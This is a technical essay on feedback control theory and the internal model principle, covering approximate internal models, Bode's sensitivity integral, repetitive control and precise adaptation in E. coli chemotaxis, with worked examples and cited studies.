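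Ma and Khalil compare the controllers only at large gains, so their result doesn't show how much gain each one needs for stability. As the first section noted, *Approximate Nonlinear Regulation via Identification-Based Adaptive Internal Models* reports that adding a model to a nonlinear design typically raises the gain needed. A model can also disturb the transient when the gains are moderate. One solution is the *conditional servocompensator*, which acts as an internal model only when the error is close to zero. When the error is larger, it behaves as an ordinary stable system, which improves the transient, and the final error is still zero. Memon and Khalil extend it to a wider range of feedback designs in *Lyapunov Redesign Approach to Output Regulation of Nonlinear Systems Using Conditional Servocompensators*.

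*Asymptotic tracking by funnel control with internal models* (Berger, Hackl and Trenn, 2023) reports a simulation of a funnel controller on an unstable plant of relative degree two, with and without an internal model of the reference, 2 + sin(10πt). Both versions keep the error within its limit, which narrows to 0.2. Without the model, the error keeps oscillating inside that limit, and so do the gain and the controller's output. With the model, the error tends to zero, and the gain also oscillates less. Because the error stays further from its limit, Berger, Hackl and Trenn expect this version to be less sensitive to measurement noise, though they leave a proof to future work. The version with the model works only for references of the kind built into the model, whereas the plain funnel controller accepts any smooth enough reference.

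### Small error without high gain

High gain is not the only way to achieve practical regulation. Marconi and Praly (2006), in *Practical Output Regulation without High-Gain*, keep the feedback gain fixed and reduce the error by improving an approximate internal model. They start from an ideal controller that would give an error of exactly zero:

η̇ = Fη + Gu, u = γ(η) + κ(y)

The first equation is a stable filter that processes the controller's own past output. In the ideal steady state, the filter's state η determines the control input needed next, and the function γ computes that input from η. Together, the filter and γ form the internal model. The term κ(y) is ordinary feedback of the measured output y, which keeps the loop stable.

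Such a γ always exists if the filter has enough variables, and 2(r + n) + 2 is enough, where r is the number of variables in the exosystem and n the number in the plant's zero dynamics. Computing γ exactly involves solving a partial differential equation, so Marconi and Praly replace it with an approximation that differs from it by at most δ. They prove that for every tolerance ε there is a δ small enough to keep the long-run error below ε. The feedback κ may need a fairly large gain to stabilise the loop, but κ stays the same as ε shrinks, so the gain does not have to rise.

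The approximation works much like a look-up table. The designer covers the system's possible long-run states with a grid of points and stores the required input and an approximate filter state for each point. The controller computes its output by comparing its present η with the stored filter states. A finer grid gives a smaller error, but the theorem gives no practical rule for how fine the grid must be, because δ depends on constants of a function that the proof only shows to exist.

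Marconi and Praly (2008), in *Uniform Practical Nonlinear Output Regulation*, contrast their method with two older approaches. High-gain feedback handles a wide class of signals, but it is sensitive to sensor noise and requires a minimum-phase plant, whereas their method needs only zero dynamics that feedback can stabilise. The other approach represents the required input by a polynomial or power series, which a linear internal model can generate, but the model usually needs more variables as the tolerance shrinks. Marconi and Praly emphasise that their method does not need a higher gain near zero error or a larger internal model as the tolerance shrinks. The look-up table does have to grow, however, so a tighter tolerance still requires a more detailed description of the signal.

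For periodic signals, a designer can also reduce the error by adding oscillators. In *Nonlinear Robust Periodic Output Regulation of Minimum Phase Systems* (2021), the controller contains oscillators at multiples of the signal's basic frequency, and the feedback gain stays the same as more are added. The size of the remaining error, measured over a full period, is inversely proportional to the number of oscillators, so exact regulation would take infinitely many.

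Even a rough model can replace a great deal of gain. Suppose the disturbance in the room is a sine wave with amplitude 1 and ω = 1, and the delay is again 0.05. A gain of k = 10 leaves an error of 0.1. Adding an oscillator with a gain of 10, whose frequency is off by one per cent, reduces the error to 0.002, and the loop remains stable. Without the oscillator, the same error would require a gain of about 500, which is sixteen times the largest gain at which the loop is stable with this delay.

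## What a tolerance costs when bandwidth is limited

The oscillator in the last example ran at slightly the wrong frequency, yet it had the same effect as a gain of 500. The acceptable error in a model depends on the tolerance, while how much the model saves depends on the loop's usable *bandwidth*, the range of frequencies over which the loop behaves as designed. Both can be calculated for linear loops.

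### The gain that a tolerance requires

Let ε be the tolerance as a fraction of the error that the disturbance would cause without control. As the proof by frequency showed, the loop meets it at the disturbance's frequency ω₀ if the sensitivity |S| = 1/|1 + L| is at most ε there. Since |1 + L| is never larger than 1 + |L|, this requires

|L(iω₀)| ≥ 1/ε − 1

*Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control* (Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin, 1997) gives the same bound. For ε = 0.01, the loop gain must be at least 99, and a gain of 101 is enough at any phase if the loop is stable.

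In the original room, ẋ = u + d, a sine wave disturbance of size 1 and frequency 1 radian per hour would swing the temperature by 1 degree. There are two ways to reduce this to 0.01 degrees. One is to amplify everything, as u = −100x did in the previous section. The loop gain is then 100/ω, which is large enough at ω = 1 but also stays above 1 up to 100 radians per hour. The other is to keep a gain of 10 and add a damped oscillator with the transfer function

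2Kcs/(s² + 2cs + ω₀²)

At s = iω₀ the first and last terms of the denominator cancel, and the expression equals K. With K = 90 and a small damping c, the controller has a gain of 100 at ω₀ and little more than 10 at most other frequencies, so the loop gain falls below 1 near 10 radians per hour.

Electrical engineers use this damped oscillator in the inverters that connect solar panels to the grid. According to *Comparison between PI and PR current controllers in grid connected PV inverters* (2014), an undamped oscillator can cause stability problems because its gain is infinite at the grid frequency. A damped oscillator has finite gain, which leaves only a very small error, and it suits digital hardware with limited precision.

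The damped oscillator is an approximate internal model because it keeps oscillating at nearly the right frequency for a time of about 1/c after its input stops, so it can produce almost all of the control signal from a very small error.

### How accurate the model has to be

For a steady draught, the approximate model is a *leaky integrator*, which gradually loses its stored value. In the room, let

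u = −10x − 10z, with ż = x − az

where a is the leak rate. Once the temperature has settled, z = x/a, so u = −(10 + 10/a)x. A draught of size 1 then leaves an error of 1/(10 + 10/a).

| Leak rate a, per hour | Long-run error in degrees | Time for the stored value to halve without input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 42 minutes |
| 0.11 | 0.01 | 6 hours |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 69 hours |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

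With these gains, the error would be 0.1 without the integrator. Keeping the error within a tolerance of 0.01 requires a leak rate of at most 0.11, and exact regulation requires no leak. The tolerance thus determines how accurate the internal model must be, and the perfect integrator of the internal model principle is the limiting case of zero tolerance.

The same holds for a sine wave. If the controller has a gain of 10 and an undamped oscillator of gain 10, and the disturbance has frequency 1, a tolerance of 0.01 allows the oscillator's frequency to be wrong by about 5 per cent, and a tolerance of 0.001 allows it to be wrong by half a per cent.

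These figures assume fixed gains. With a proportional gain k and an integral gain k₁, the error is 1/(k + k₁/a), so a designer who can set k = 100 needs no integrator to reach 0.01. With the previous section's three-minute delay, however, k must stay below 31, so at least 69 of the required 100 must come from k₁/a. The integrator must also leak slowly, because a fast-leaking one behaves like proportional gain. If k = 10 and k₁/a = 90, the delayed loop is stable only for leak rates below about 2 per hour. The stored value then takes at least half an hour, ten times the delay, to fade to 37 per cent. So in this design, delay and a tight tolerance together require some memory of the draught.

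Weitenberg, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Decentralized Secondary Frequency Control in Power Systems*, study leaky integrators in electricity grids. When supply and demand differ, the grid's frequency moves away from its nominal 50 or 60 hertz. Each generator in their model measures the frequency locally and adjusts its power with a leaky integrator, without communicating with the others. The frequency settles at a deviation of

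(power imbalance) / Σ(Dᵢ + 1/Kᵢ)

where Dᵢ is the damping at generator i and Kᵢ sets its leak. This has the same form as the room's error, and small enough leaks keep the deviation inside any chosen band around zero.

Setting every Kᵢ to zero would make regulation exact, but Weitenberg and colleagues consider that impractical. If one generator's measurement is slightly too high and another's is correct, no single grid frequency makes both measured errors zero. At least one integrator then keeps accumulating forever. This happens for any difference between the measurements, however small, whereas leaky integrators can settle. An approximate model is therefore the better choice here even for an engineer who could build an exact one. (Cells have leaky integrators too, since the molecules that store the integral decay.)

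### Bode's integral

High gain at one frequency also affects the others. Hendrik Bode, who worked on feedback amplifiers, found the law that governs this in the 1940s:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = 0

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. The two areas cancel, so suppressing disturbances in one band always amplifies them in another. Engineers call this the *waterbed effect*, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it elsewhere.

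For the law to hold, the closed loop must be stable, L must have no unstable poles, and its relative degree must be at least two, meaning that L falls at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. Seron and colleagues prove the result by integrating ln S around the right half of the complex plane. Under the first two conditions, S has no zeros or poles inside that region, so the contour integral is zero by Cauchy's theorem. Under the third, the distant part of the contour contributes nothing, which leaves the integral above.

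The physical reason is lag, as in the loop with delay. When the loop gain falls as 1/ω², the correction lags by nearly half a cycle at high frequencies, so it adds to the error.

The original room with proportional control does not meet the third condition, because its loop gain k/ω falls too slowly. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) shows that the integral for a stable plant depends on how much feedback speeds up the system's response. Its formula gives −πk/2 for the room. Feedback does not amplify disturbances at any frequency, and raising the gain only improves regulation.

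Seron and colleagues prove that with a delay of any length, the total is exactly zero even if L falls only as 1/ω. With the three-minute delay and k = 10, disturbances near 23 radians per hour have 1.6 times the effect they would have without control. Raising k to 30 cuts the steady error to a third but raises the worst amplification to 26. Adding an integrator of gain 10 to the loop with k = 10 reduces the steady error further and leaves the worst amplification at 1.6, even if the integrator leaks at a rate of 0.11.

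### Narrow and wide suppression

Reducing disturbances to a fraction ε of their size requires an area equal to the width of the band multiplied by ln(1/ε). The daily cycle, for example, has a frequency of 0.26 radians per hour. A controller with an oscillator might reduce disturbances to a hundredth in a band 0.1 radians per hour wide, which covers all periods from about 20 to 30 hours. This requires an area of 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46. A controller without a model might reduce all disturbances slower than 10 radians per hour to a hundredth, which requires an area of 46.

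Suppose the loop can spread the amplification over another 20 radians per hour of usable bandwidth. The peak amplification is lowest when the spread is even. The narrow design then amplifies signals in that range by a factor of e^(0.46/20), or about 1.02, and the wide one by e^(46/20), or about 10. In general, if a loop suppresses signals to a fraction ε over a band of width B and has a width W left for amplification, its peak amplification is at least (1/ε)^(B/W).

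| Suppressed to | Over, rad/h | Amplification spread over, rad/h | Area | Worst amplification, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 20 | 46 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 20 | 69 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2,000 | 46 | 1.02 |

Seron and colleagues prove a more general version that also accounts for unstable plants and the small effects that remain beyond the usable bandwidth.

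Tenfold amplification leaves the loop barely robust, even if no disturbance occurs at the amplified frequencies. The distance of L from −1, the value at which the loop becomes unstable, is 1/|S|. When |S| is 10, this distance is 0.1, and a change of about a tenth in the plant's response can destabilise the loop.

Perfect suppression at a single frequency takes only a finite area, even though ln|S| goes to minus infinity there. If |S| is zero at ω₀ and rises linearly to 1 at 0.05 on either side, the area is 0.1, compared with 0.46 for suppression to a hundredth across the same band. So exact regulation of a disturbance with a precisely known frequency takes little area, and most of the area goes to covering a range of frequencies.

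Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, the printed version of a 1989 lecture, explains why a designer cannot in practice avoid large amplification by spreading it thinly over an enormous frequency range, although this can work in theory. It requires L to follow a precise path around −1 across the whole range, and real hardware is not that predictable at high frequencies because of unmodelled dynamics, digital sampling and power limits. Stein calls the range where the hardware is predictable enough the "available bandwidth" and stresses that the hardware determines it, whatever controller the designer chooses. Emami-Naeini and de Roover add that thin spreading is impossible even in theory for plants with unstable zero dynamics, because amplification counts for less in the balance as frequency increases.

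When the tolerance is tight and the available bandwidth is small, a controller with high gain at the disturbance's frequencies and moderate gain elsewhere is therefore better on balance.

### The trade-off in repetitive control

Machines that repeat a motion often use *repetitive control*. The internal model is a memory that stores one cycle of the signal and plays it back during the next, so the model can generate any signal that repeats with the same period. In the ideal case the sensitivity is S = 1 − e^(−iωT), where T is the period. S is zero at the repetition frequency and all its multiples, the *harmonics*, and its magnitude is 2 midway between them. The average of ln|S| over frequency is zero, as Bode's integral requires.

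In *Optimal Performance Trade-offs in Repetitive Control*, Pipeleers, Demeulenaere and colleagues (2009) measured the consequences on a spindle turning 20 times a second in an air bearing. Small actuators deform the bearing's surface to keep the spindle's axis still. The error has a periodic part, from imbalance and imperfect bearing surfaces, and a non-periodic part, from measurement noise. They compared the basic controller, with a memory of one cycle, with two controllers that combine the last five cycles in different proportions.

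| Controller | Periodic disturbance remaining, worst case | Worst amplification | Periodic error, nm | Other error, nm | Total, nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95.2 | 2.4 | 95.2 |
| One cycle | 0.13 | 2 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| Five cycles, balanced | 0.022 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Five cycles, strongest suppression | 0.0013 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The errors are root-mean-square values in the horizontal direction, and the total combines the two parts. The controller that suppresses the periodic part most strongly amplifies so much noise that its total error is larger than that of the balanced design. In the vertical direction, it has the largest total error of the three controllers.

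The first two columns of figures come from the design calculation, whose worst case covers small errors in the assumed period. The one-cycle memory is an exact model and would have removed the periodic error completely at exactly 20 turns per second, but the spindle ran at 19.968. This 0.16 per cent difference left an error of 4.3 nanometres. Such mismatches do the most damage at the higher harmonics, according to *A survey of repetitive control in varying frequency conditions*, because an error in the basic frequency shifts the tenth harmonic ten times as far. The five-cycle controllers are less sensitive to the mismatch because they suppress a wider band around each harmonic.

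### When the cost disappears

Bode's integral shows that suppressing disturbances over a wide band means amplifying others, but it does not prove that a controller needs a model. A loop with tenfold amplification can still meet its tolerance if its plant is known well enough and little else disturbs it. The amplification can also be small, as the last two rows of the table of amplifications show. Halving disturbances over the wide band need not amplify others by more than a factor of 1.4. With 2,000 radians per hour available, even suppressing disturbances to a hundredth need amplify others by only 2 per cent.

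*The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (Muramatsu, 2025) analyses a method related to repetitive control that avoids the trade-off. Like the room without delay, its loop falls off slowly enough at high frequencies to make Bode's integral negative. In one example, the controller has a bandwidth of 100 radians per second and suppresses the harmonics of a disturbance up to about 10 radians per second. Widening the suppressed bands from 0.1 to 0.25 radians per second on either side of each harmonic lowers the integral from −51 to −157, without amplification at the frequencies that the digital controller can handle. When the bandwidth is reduced to 1 radian per second or less, local amplification returns. The design also inverts a model of the plant, so it replaces some knowledge of the disturbance with knowledge of the plant.

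The available bandwidth is often hard to determine. Stein used 40 radians per second for the X-29, an experimental aircraft so unstable that it could not fly without automatic control. Instability makes the amplified area exceed the suppressed area, and his figures imply that the peak amplification is at least 1.7. Stein attributed the limit of 40 mainly to airframe vibrations, but Grauer (2025) found in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* that these start at about 70 radians per second. Using 70 in the same formula lowers the minimum peak amplification to 1.4. A conclusion that a system must contain a model because high gain would cause too much amplification is similarly sensitive to the bandwidth estimate.

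A model saves bandwidth only if the disturbance is concentrated in narrow frequency bands. If a draught varies irregularly, with equal strength at all frequencies up to 10 radians per hour, a controller driven by the error has to suppress the whole band, which requires the full area of 46 with or without a model of the draught. The same is true of a sine wave that could have any frequency in that range, unless the controller first identifies the frequency and adjusts its oscillator to match. Bode's integral does not apply directly to a controller that adjusts itself in this way, or to the funnel controller of the previous section, because neither is linear with fixed parameters.

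## A theorem for systems that adapt approximately

Bode's integral applies only to linear loops. A living cell is not linear, and it has no established division into a plant and a controller. Biologists also work in the opposite direction from engineers, trying to infer structure from observed behaviour. Andrews, Sontag and Iglesias (2008), in *An approximate internal model principle*, prove a theorem for this situation. If a nonlinear system detects an outside signal and then adapts to it approximately, it contains an approximate internal model of that signal. In biology, *adaptation* means regulation against a persistent signal, in which the output reacts at first and then returns to its usual value.

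One assumption about how the system approaches perfection reconciles the theorem with the earlier finding that high gain can keep errors small without a model.

### Sontag's exact theorem

Andrews and colleagues extend a theorem that Sontag proved in 2003 for errors that tend to zero. Its linear version, in terms of polynomials, appeared earlier. The nonlinear version treats the system as a whole:

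ẋ = f(x) + d·g(x), e = h(x)

Here x lists all the state variables, d is the outside signal and the error e is the output.

The usual requirement of robustness against changes in the plant makes little sense here, because there is no controller to single out. Sontag adds that it would be hard to check in an organism. In the bacterium *E. coli*, for example, adaptation would have to stay perfect even with arbitrary direct connections from chemicals outside the cell to the motors that propel it. So he assumes *signal detection* instead, which means that sudden changes in d must show up in e. Like robustness, this excludes the trivial system whose output is always zero. The assumption suits organisms, which often need to notice a change before they settle down again, but not a car's suspension, which ideally should not respond to a bump at all.

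The formal version uses the relative degree r, here counted from the outside signal d instead of the control input. The r-th derivative of e is then the first in which d appears, and it has the form

b(x) + a(x)·d

and signal detection requires that r is the same everywhere and that a(x) is never zero. Anyone who knew the state and this derivative could then solve for d.

Sontag also assumes two technical conditions that guarantee suitable coordinates exist. All linear systems meet them. He then proves that exact adaptation implies an internal model. In these coordinates, the model is a part of the state, z, that obeys ż = f₂(e, z), so only the error drives it. Bin and colleagues note that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that violates them may still contain a model.

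The change of coordinates matters because the model may be invisible in the original equations. Shoval, Alon and Sontag (2010), in *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems*, give a simple example:

ẋ = −x + d, ė = −x − e + d

The signal d reaches e both directly and through x, with opposite signs. If d is constant, x settles at d, the two effects cancel, and e tends to zero. The system has no feedback from e to x and no visible integrator. But if z = x − e, subtracting the second equation from the first gives ż = e, so z integrates the error. Shoval and colleagues caution that such a variable may be a mathematical construct with no biological meaning, so there may be no molecule whose concentration is z.

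### Three definitions

Andrews and colleagues let the system depend on a parameter, here called μ, that measures its distance from perfection:

ẋ = f(x, μ) + d·g(x, μ), e = h(x, μ)

They assume that f, g and h are smooth functions of both x and μ, and their proof uses the values at μ = 0. A quantity is *of order μ* if it is at most a fixed multiple of μ once μ is small enough. The definitions are then:

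- *Signal detection*: the relative degree r exists and does not depend on μ.
- *Approximate adaptation*: the error and its first r derivatives all end up of order μ.
- *Approximate internal model*: a part of the system, with state z and driven only by e, has an output φ(z) that can stay within order μ of d while e is of order μ.

The condition on the derivatives excludes errors that are small but change fast. The error μ sin(t/μ) never exceeds μ, yet its derivative, cos(t/μ), reaches 1. In the room, where ẋ = u + d, the heat pump's output would then differ from −d by as much as 1.

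A small change to the example of Shoval and colleagues shows how the definitions fit together. Suppose the route through x is slightly too weak:

ẋ = −x + d, ė = −(1 − μ)x − e + d

For constant d, x still settles at d, but the cancellation is incomplete and the error settles at μd. The variable z = x − e now obeys

ż = (1 − μ)e − μz

This is a leaky integrator with leak rate μ. It settles at (1 − μ)d, which differs from d by μd. The regulation error, the leak and the inaccuracy of the stored value therefore shrink together.

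### The proof

The proof starts from Sontag's limiting states, as in the exact case. For each starting state of the exosystem, these states give a motion of the whole system along which the error and its first r derivatives stay within their bounds at all times, not just eventually.

Andrews and colleagues then change coordinates. They take the error and its first r − 1 derivatives as new variables, ζ₁ = e, ζ₂ = ė and so on up to ζr. They choose the remaining variables, z, so that d does not enter their equations directly:

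ζ̇₁ = ζ₂, …, ζ̇r = b(ζ, z, μ) + a(ζ, z, μ)·d

ż = f₂(e, z, μ)

(One line of the paper interchanges the definitions of a and b. As above, a is the factor that multiplies the outside signal.)

If the error were zero at all times, every ζ would be zero, and so would ζ̇r. The last of the ζ equations would reduce to 0 = b + a·d, which gives d = −b/a. This suggests the output for the internal model:

φ(z) = −b(0, z, 0)/a(0, z, 0)

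The value φ(z) is the outside signal that would be consistent with zero error, given the current z. In the exact case the proof ends here, because z evolves with e = 0 and φ(z) equals d at every moment.

When the error is only small, solving the same equation for d gives

d = (ζ̇r − b(ζ, z, μ))/a(ζ, z, μ)

This differs from φ(z) in having the extra term ζ̇r, which is of order μ by the definition of approximate adaptation, and in using the values of a and b at small ζ and μ instead of at zero. Since a and b are smooth, shifting their arguments by order μ changes their values by order μ. Since a is not zero, their quotient also changes by order μ. Hence φ(z) is within order μ of d.

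That last step also requires z to stay in a bounded region that does not grow as μ shrinks, and a to stay away from zero there. The paper relies on both without listing them as assumptions.

In the modified example, r = 1, a = 1 and b = −(1 − μ)z − (2 − μ)e, so φ(z) = z.

The result is close to a corollary of the exact theorem. Under these assumptions, the system at μ = 0 can hold its error at exactly zero against every signal in the class, so it contains an exact internal model. Because the system depends smoothly on μ, it changes little when μ is close to 0. The theorem adds to Sontag's by showing that the model's error is at most of the same order as the regulation error.

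### A bacterium's receptors

*E. coli* swims towards nutrients by comparing the present concentration of an attractant with the recent past, which requires it to adapt to any steady concentration. Andrews and colleagues apply their theorem to a model of the receptors involved. Enzymes switch receptors on and off by adding and removing methyl groups, and only methylated receptors can be active in this model. Let x₁ be the number of methylated receptors without attractant and x₂ the number with attractant bound. If d is the attractant concentration,

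ẋ₁ = p₁ − c₁α₁x₁ − k₊d·x₁ + k₋x₂

ẋ₂ = p₂ − c₂α₂x₂ + k₊d·x₁ − k₋x₂

One enzyme supplies methylated receptors at rates p₁ and p₂, which are constant because the enzyme is *saturated*, meaning it works at full speed. The fractions α₁ and α₂ of the receptors are active, and a second enzyme, CheB, demethylates active receptors at rates c₁ and c₂. The terms with k₊ and k₋ describe binding and unbinding. The total activity, A = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂, controls the motors.

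Adding the two equations removes the binding terms. Let B = x₁ + x₂ be the total number of methylated receptors. If CheB works equally fast on both kinds, so that c₁ = c₂ = c, then

Ḃ = p₁ + p₂ − cA

The right-hand side is zero only if A = (p₁ + p₂)/c, which does not depend on the attractant. Taking e = p₁ + p₂ − cA as the error gives Ḃ = e, the integrator that Sontag found in this model. If α₁ and α₂ differ, binding changes the activity at once, so the system also detects the attractant, with relative degree 1.

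This perfect adaptation survives changes in the binding rates, but it requires c₁ and c₂ to be exactly equal, and nothing in the chemistry forces two rates to match. If c₂ = c + μ, the sum becomes

Ḃ = e − μα₂x₂

and the error settles at μα₂x₂ instead of zero. For illustration, let p₁ = c = k₊ = k₋ = 1, p₂ = 0, α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = 0.1:

| Attractant d | B, equal rates | Activity, equal rates | Activity, μ = 0.01 | Activity, μ = 0.1 |
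|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.23 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.985 |
| 10 | 7.16 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.940 |

The activity hardly changes, while B rises with the attractant and so acts as the cell's record of it. For these numbers, the proof's formula for reading the attractant from the record is

φ(B) = 1.1(0.5B − 1)/(1 − 0.1B)

When the true concentration is 10, the record gives 10 with equal rates, 9.7 at μ = 0.01 and 7.9 at μ = 0.1. Reducing the mismatch tenfold reduces the error in the activity about ninefold and the error in the record about eightfold. At μ = 0.1 the activity is off by 6 per cent and the record by 21 per cent. Both errors can still be "of order μ", because the term allows any fixed multiple of μ.

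Andrews and colleagues expect similar results if other idealisations fail, such as the assumption that the methylating enzyme is saturated. Without saturation, the equations for methylated and unmethylated receptors are no longer independent, and the analysis they cite covers only a linearised version. How precisely real bacteria adapt has to be measured.

### Why high gain escapes the theorem

Consider the room with proportional gain 1/μ:

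ẋ = −x/μ + d, e = x

As shown earlier, a constant or sine wave disturbance of size 1 leaves an error of at most μ. For a sine wave of frequency ω, the error's derivative is at most ωμ. The disturbance appears in the first derivative of e for every μ. The system therefore meets the definitions of detecting its input and adapting approximately. But its only state variable is the error, so it has no z to serve as a model. Without z, φ would have to be a constant, and no constant is close to every disturbance.

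Andrews and colleagues exclude this system by assumption, though they do not discuss it. They require f to be smooth in μ and defined at μ = 0, but −x/μ is undefined there. For this system, their proof fails at the step that compares b at a small error with b at zero error. Since b = −x/μ, changing x by μ changes b by 1, the full size of the disturbance.

Changing the units does not help. If one measures time in multiples of μ, the equation becomes

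dx/ds = −x + μd, with s = t/μ

This is smooth at μ = 0, but the factor in front of d is zero there. The limiting system no longer responds to the disturbance, so the assumption of signal detection fails instead.

The same applies to more complicated high-gain systems. Andrews and colleagues mention that their theorem is closely related to *almost disturbance decoupling*, the design of feedback that makes the effect of a disturbance as small as desired. *Nonlinear almost disturbance decoupling* (Marino, Respondek and colleagues, 1994) constructs such feedback for a class of nonlinear plants, in much the same coordinates as the proof above. The controller computes the control input from the plant's present state and has no memory of its own. If the plant starts at rest, the integral of its squared output is at most r/k times that of the squared disturbances, where k is the gain and r here is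 the relative degree counted from the control input. Setting μ = 1/k gives another family whose equations blow up as μ goes to zero.

*Almost Invariant Subspaces* (Willems, 1981), which introduced much of this theory for linear systems, describes the limit of such a family. Ordinary inputs can keep the state as close as desired to certain sets, but not inside them. Staying inside may take impulses, which are infinitely strong and infinitely short. In the room, infinite gain would remove any starting error instantly, which no ordinary differential equation describes.

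A system can therefore approach perfect regulation in two ways. It can come close to an ordinary system that regulates exactly, in which case the theorem applies and it has an approximate model. Or it can rely on ever stronger amplification, with no ordinary system at the limit, in which case it may have no model.

### One system at a fixed tolerance

A real cell has only one value of μ, whereas the theorem concerns a family of systems as μ tends to zero. For a single system, "of order μ" rules out nothing, because any finite discrepancy is some multiple of μ. Observing that a bacterium's activity returns to within 1 per cent of its usual value is therefore not enough to show that the theorem applies to it.

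The algebra in the proof is more useful here than the theorem. Take a system with relative degree 1 and a constant a, so that ė = b(e, z) + a·d, and let φ(z) = −b(0, z)/a. Suppose that b changes by at most p for each unit of change in e. Then

|d − φ(z)| ≤ (|ė| + p|e|)/|a|

This holds at every moment for any single system of this form and doesn't require taking a limit. The number p measures how strongly the system corrects an error directly rather than through z.

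In the room with gain k and an integrator, p = k and φ(z) = k₁z. Suppose the disturbance is a constant 1 and the error has settled at 0.01. If k = 10, the inequality implies that k₁z is within 0.1 of the disturbance, so the stored signal offsets at least 90 per cent of it. If k = 100, k₁z only has to be within 1 of the disturbance, so the stored signal may be zero.

Whether a tolerance ε implies an internal model therefore depends on the product pε. If pε is small compared with the disturbance, and the error also changes slowly, some internal variable must carry a good copy of the signal. If pε is as large as the disturbance, we cannot tell from small errors whether the system has a model, so we need an independent upper limit on its direct gain before we can infer a model from good performance. In the room, the three-minute delay provided such a limit.

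### Generating a signal or relaying it

An internal variable z that carries a copy of the signal may still be unable to produce that signal on its own, because the definition of an approximate internal model allows the error to drive z all the time. For an integrator, ż = e, an error of size μ that lasts for a time 1/μ moves z by 1, which is the full size of a unit disturbance. Over long periods, then, the signal in z may come entirely from errors that are negligible at any given moment.

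The receptor model behaves this way when the two demethylation rates differ. Suppose that an experimenter could hold the activity exactly at its target, so that e = 0, after the cell had adapted to a high attractant level. With the numbers used above,

Ḃ = −0.125μ(B − 2)

and B fades towards 2, its value without attractant. It loses 63 per cent of the excess in 80 time units at μ = 0.1 and in 800 at μ = 0.01. In the undisturbed cell, the small permanent error continually replaces what leaks away. With equal rates, B would keep its value forever.

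This record persists almost unaided for periods much shorter than 1/μ, but a model of a chaotic exosystem, such as the doubling map, can run unaided only for a time proportional to ln(1/μ).

High-gain designs can have an even shorter memory. Del Vecchio (2026), in *Control systems for synthetic biology and a case-study in cell fate reprogramming*, describes the problem for engineers who build controllers out of molecules. As a cell grows and divides, it dilutes every molecule in it, so any integrator in a cell leaks at some rate γ. The remedy she describes, *quasi-integral control*, makes the integration much faster than the dilution:

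u̇ = (g/μ)(target − y) − γu

Here u is the concentration of the controlling molecule, y is the concentration it regulates, and g is a constant. If the loop is stable and the disturbance is constant, y settles within order μ of its target.

The factor 1/μ violates the smoothness assumption, but the definition of an approximate internal model can still fit. In a simple plant such as ẏ = −y + u + d with a target of zero, only the error drives u, and u settles within order μ of −d. However, shrinking μ increases only the amplification and leaves the leak rate γ unchanged, so if the error were held at zero, u would decay just as fast at μ = 0.001 as at μ = 0.1.

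## Adaptation in living cells

The receptor model in the previous section adapts perfectly only if two reaction rates are exactly equal, and no measurement could confirm that they are. But experimenters can measure how closely real bacteria return to their earlier behaviour, and whether they still return as closely after large changes in their chemistry.

### How precisely bacteria adapt

*E. coli* swims in straight runs interrupted by brief tumbles, which turn it in a new direction. A rise in attractant suppresses the tumbles until the cell adapts. In *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis* (1999), Alon, Surette and colleagues tested whether precise adaptation requires finely adjusted protein levels. They filmed swimming cells after adding enough of the attractant aspartate to saturate the response. They measured precision as the tumbling frequency of unstimulated cells divided by that of stimulated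 cells after adaptation, so a value of 1 means exact adaptation.

They first varied CheR, the enzyme that adds methyl groups to the receptors. Between 0.4 and 6 times the normal amount, the adaptation time fell from 23 minutes to about 1 minute and the steady tumbling frequency roughly tripled, but the precision stayed at 1 to within experimental error. Changes to other proteins gave similar results:

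| Change | Tumbles per second | Adaptation time, min | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 10 | 0.98 ± 0.05 |
| CheB at 0.4 times normal | 0.66 | 7 | 0.98 ± 0.12 |
| CheB at 12 times normal | 0.14 | 15 | 1.09 ± 0.11 |
| CheB that CheA cannot activate | 0.74 | 9 | 0.90 ± 0.13 |
| No CheZ | 1.6 | 10 | 1.1 ± 0.14 |
| Six proteins at 5 times normal | 0.30 | 3 | 1.04 ± 0.07 |

CheB removes methyl groups, and CheZ switches off the signal to the motors. The most visible feedback loop in the system was not responsible for exact adaptation, although many biologists had thought it was. In this loop, active receptors switch on an enzyme called CheA, which activates CheB. Cells without the loop still adapted (fourth row).

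The measurements establish approximate regulation. Each value is the mean of three experiments, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for normal cells runs from about 0.86 to 1.10. In the receptor model, a 10 per cent mismatch between the two rates changed the activity by 6 per cent at a high attractant level. If tumbling is roughly proportional to activity, the measurements could not have detected such a mismatch. Meir, Jakovljevic and colleagues remark in *Precision and kinetics of adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis* that biologists generally considered the adaptation precise but had made little effort to quantify the precision or find out when it fails.

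Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler had predicted this robustness in 1997. Their model uses the same assumptions about CheR and CheB as the receptor model. In their simulations, described in the Biocircuits teaching chapter *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, adaptation stayed close to exact under thousands of random parameter changes. Yi, Huang and colleagues then showed in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000) that the structure of this model contains an integrator. They also argue that robust perfect adaptation requires integral control in some form.

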